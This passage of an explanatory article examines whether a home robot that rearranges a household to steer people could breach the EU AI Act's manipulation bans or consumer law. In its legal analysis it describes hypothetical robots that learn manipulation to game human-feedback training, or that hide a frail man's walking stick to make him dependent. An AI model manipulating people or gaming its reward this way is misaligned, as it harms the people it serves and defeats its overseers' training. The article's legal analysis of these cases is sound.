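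People who want control over a robot may still want it to have some influence on them. *Responsible Personalisation*, which draws on debates among sixteen experts, argues neither for nor against robots that adapt to individuals. It cites an experiment in which people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from personalised tutoring by voice or on a screen. The questions it says designers need to think through include when guidance becomes manipulation and when support becomes dependency.

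The review also identifies drawbacks to involving people in a robot's learning. Their answers can slow the robot down and contradict each other, and it's unclear whether people stay engaged over time. If they don't, any rule that relies on asking permission is seriously weakened, because a family that taps "yes" without reading after the third week gets little protection from being asked.

### Whether a layout could be illegal in the EU

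The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation outright. The bans in its Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Guidelines from the European Commission break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

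- Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
- The system uses one of these techniques.
- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A home robot easily meets the first condition, because the Commission counts AI built into physical products. A family using the robot privately has no obligations as a deployer, but the manufacturer is still responsible and risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

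A layout might count as a manipulative technique, since the Commission doesn't limit techniques to words and screens. It mentions exploiting "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban also applies when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they let it game training on human feedback, which is close to what the teapot robot might do. However, incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

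The last two conditions are much harder to meet. The tea drinker knows where the pot is and how annoying it is to reach, so the shelf doesn't make her decision less informed. Hiding things behind cereal boxes would come closer to doing that. But drinking coffee instead of tea isn't significant harm, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, so the teapot robot would almost certainly be legal.

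A more plausible case falls under Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires significant harm, but it doesn't require that the person be less able to make an informed decision. The Commission gives the example of a robot that forces older people into activities and seriously harms their mental health. If a robot learned to keep a frail man's walking stick out of reach so that he would ask the robot for help more often, and he stopped going out, the ban might apply. But the Commission excludes AI applications that are simply inaccessible to disabled people, so storing things on a shelf that someone with a bad shoulder can't reach probably wouldn't be enough.

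These readings are uncertain because the guidelines are not binding and authoritative interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The Commission encourages providers to explain how their systems work and give users control, so a robot maker could cite its log, permission requests and undo button as precautions.

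The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 of the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. These bans, which don't address how robots rearrange homes or routines, have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The regulation also clarified that AI intended solely for convenience or user assistance doesn't count as a safety component, so tidying software is less likely to fall under the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems.

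Consumer law has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices likely to distort an average consumer's buying decisions. It could apply if a company's robot moved the tea out of reach to sell more coffee pods. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which would keep the general ban on unfair practices, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*.

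The proposal would also ban dark patterns, which Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes as online interface designs that deceive or manipulate consumers. That description doesn't cover how a robot arranges a kitchen shelf. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), consumers would gain the right to switch off four kinds of feature: uninterrupted play, certain notifications, rewards for engagement and simulated personal relationships. A sociable robot might have some of these features, but rearranging a home isn't one of them.

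The nearest equivalent to requiring a robot to ask before it makes a lasting move is a rule about purchases. A business whose AI agent makes contracts for consumers would have to ask them, at first use, whether they want to confirm every contract or only certain types, for example based on price. The rule would let a household require its robot to ask before ordering coffee pods, but it wouldn't cover moving the teapot.
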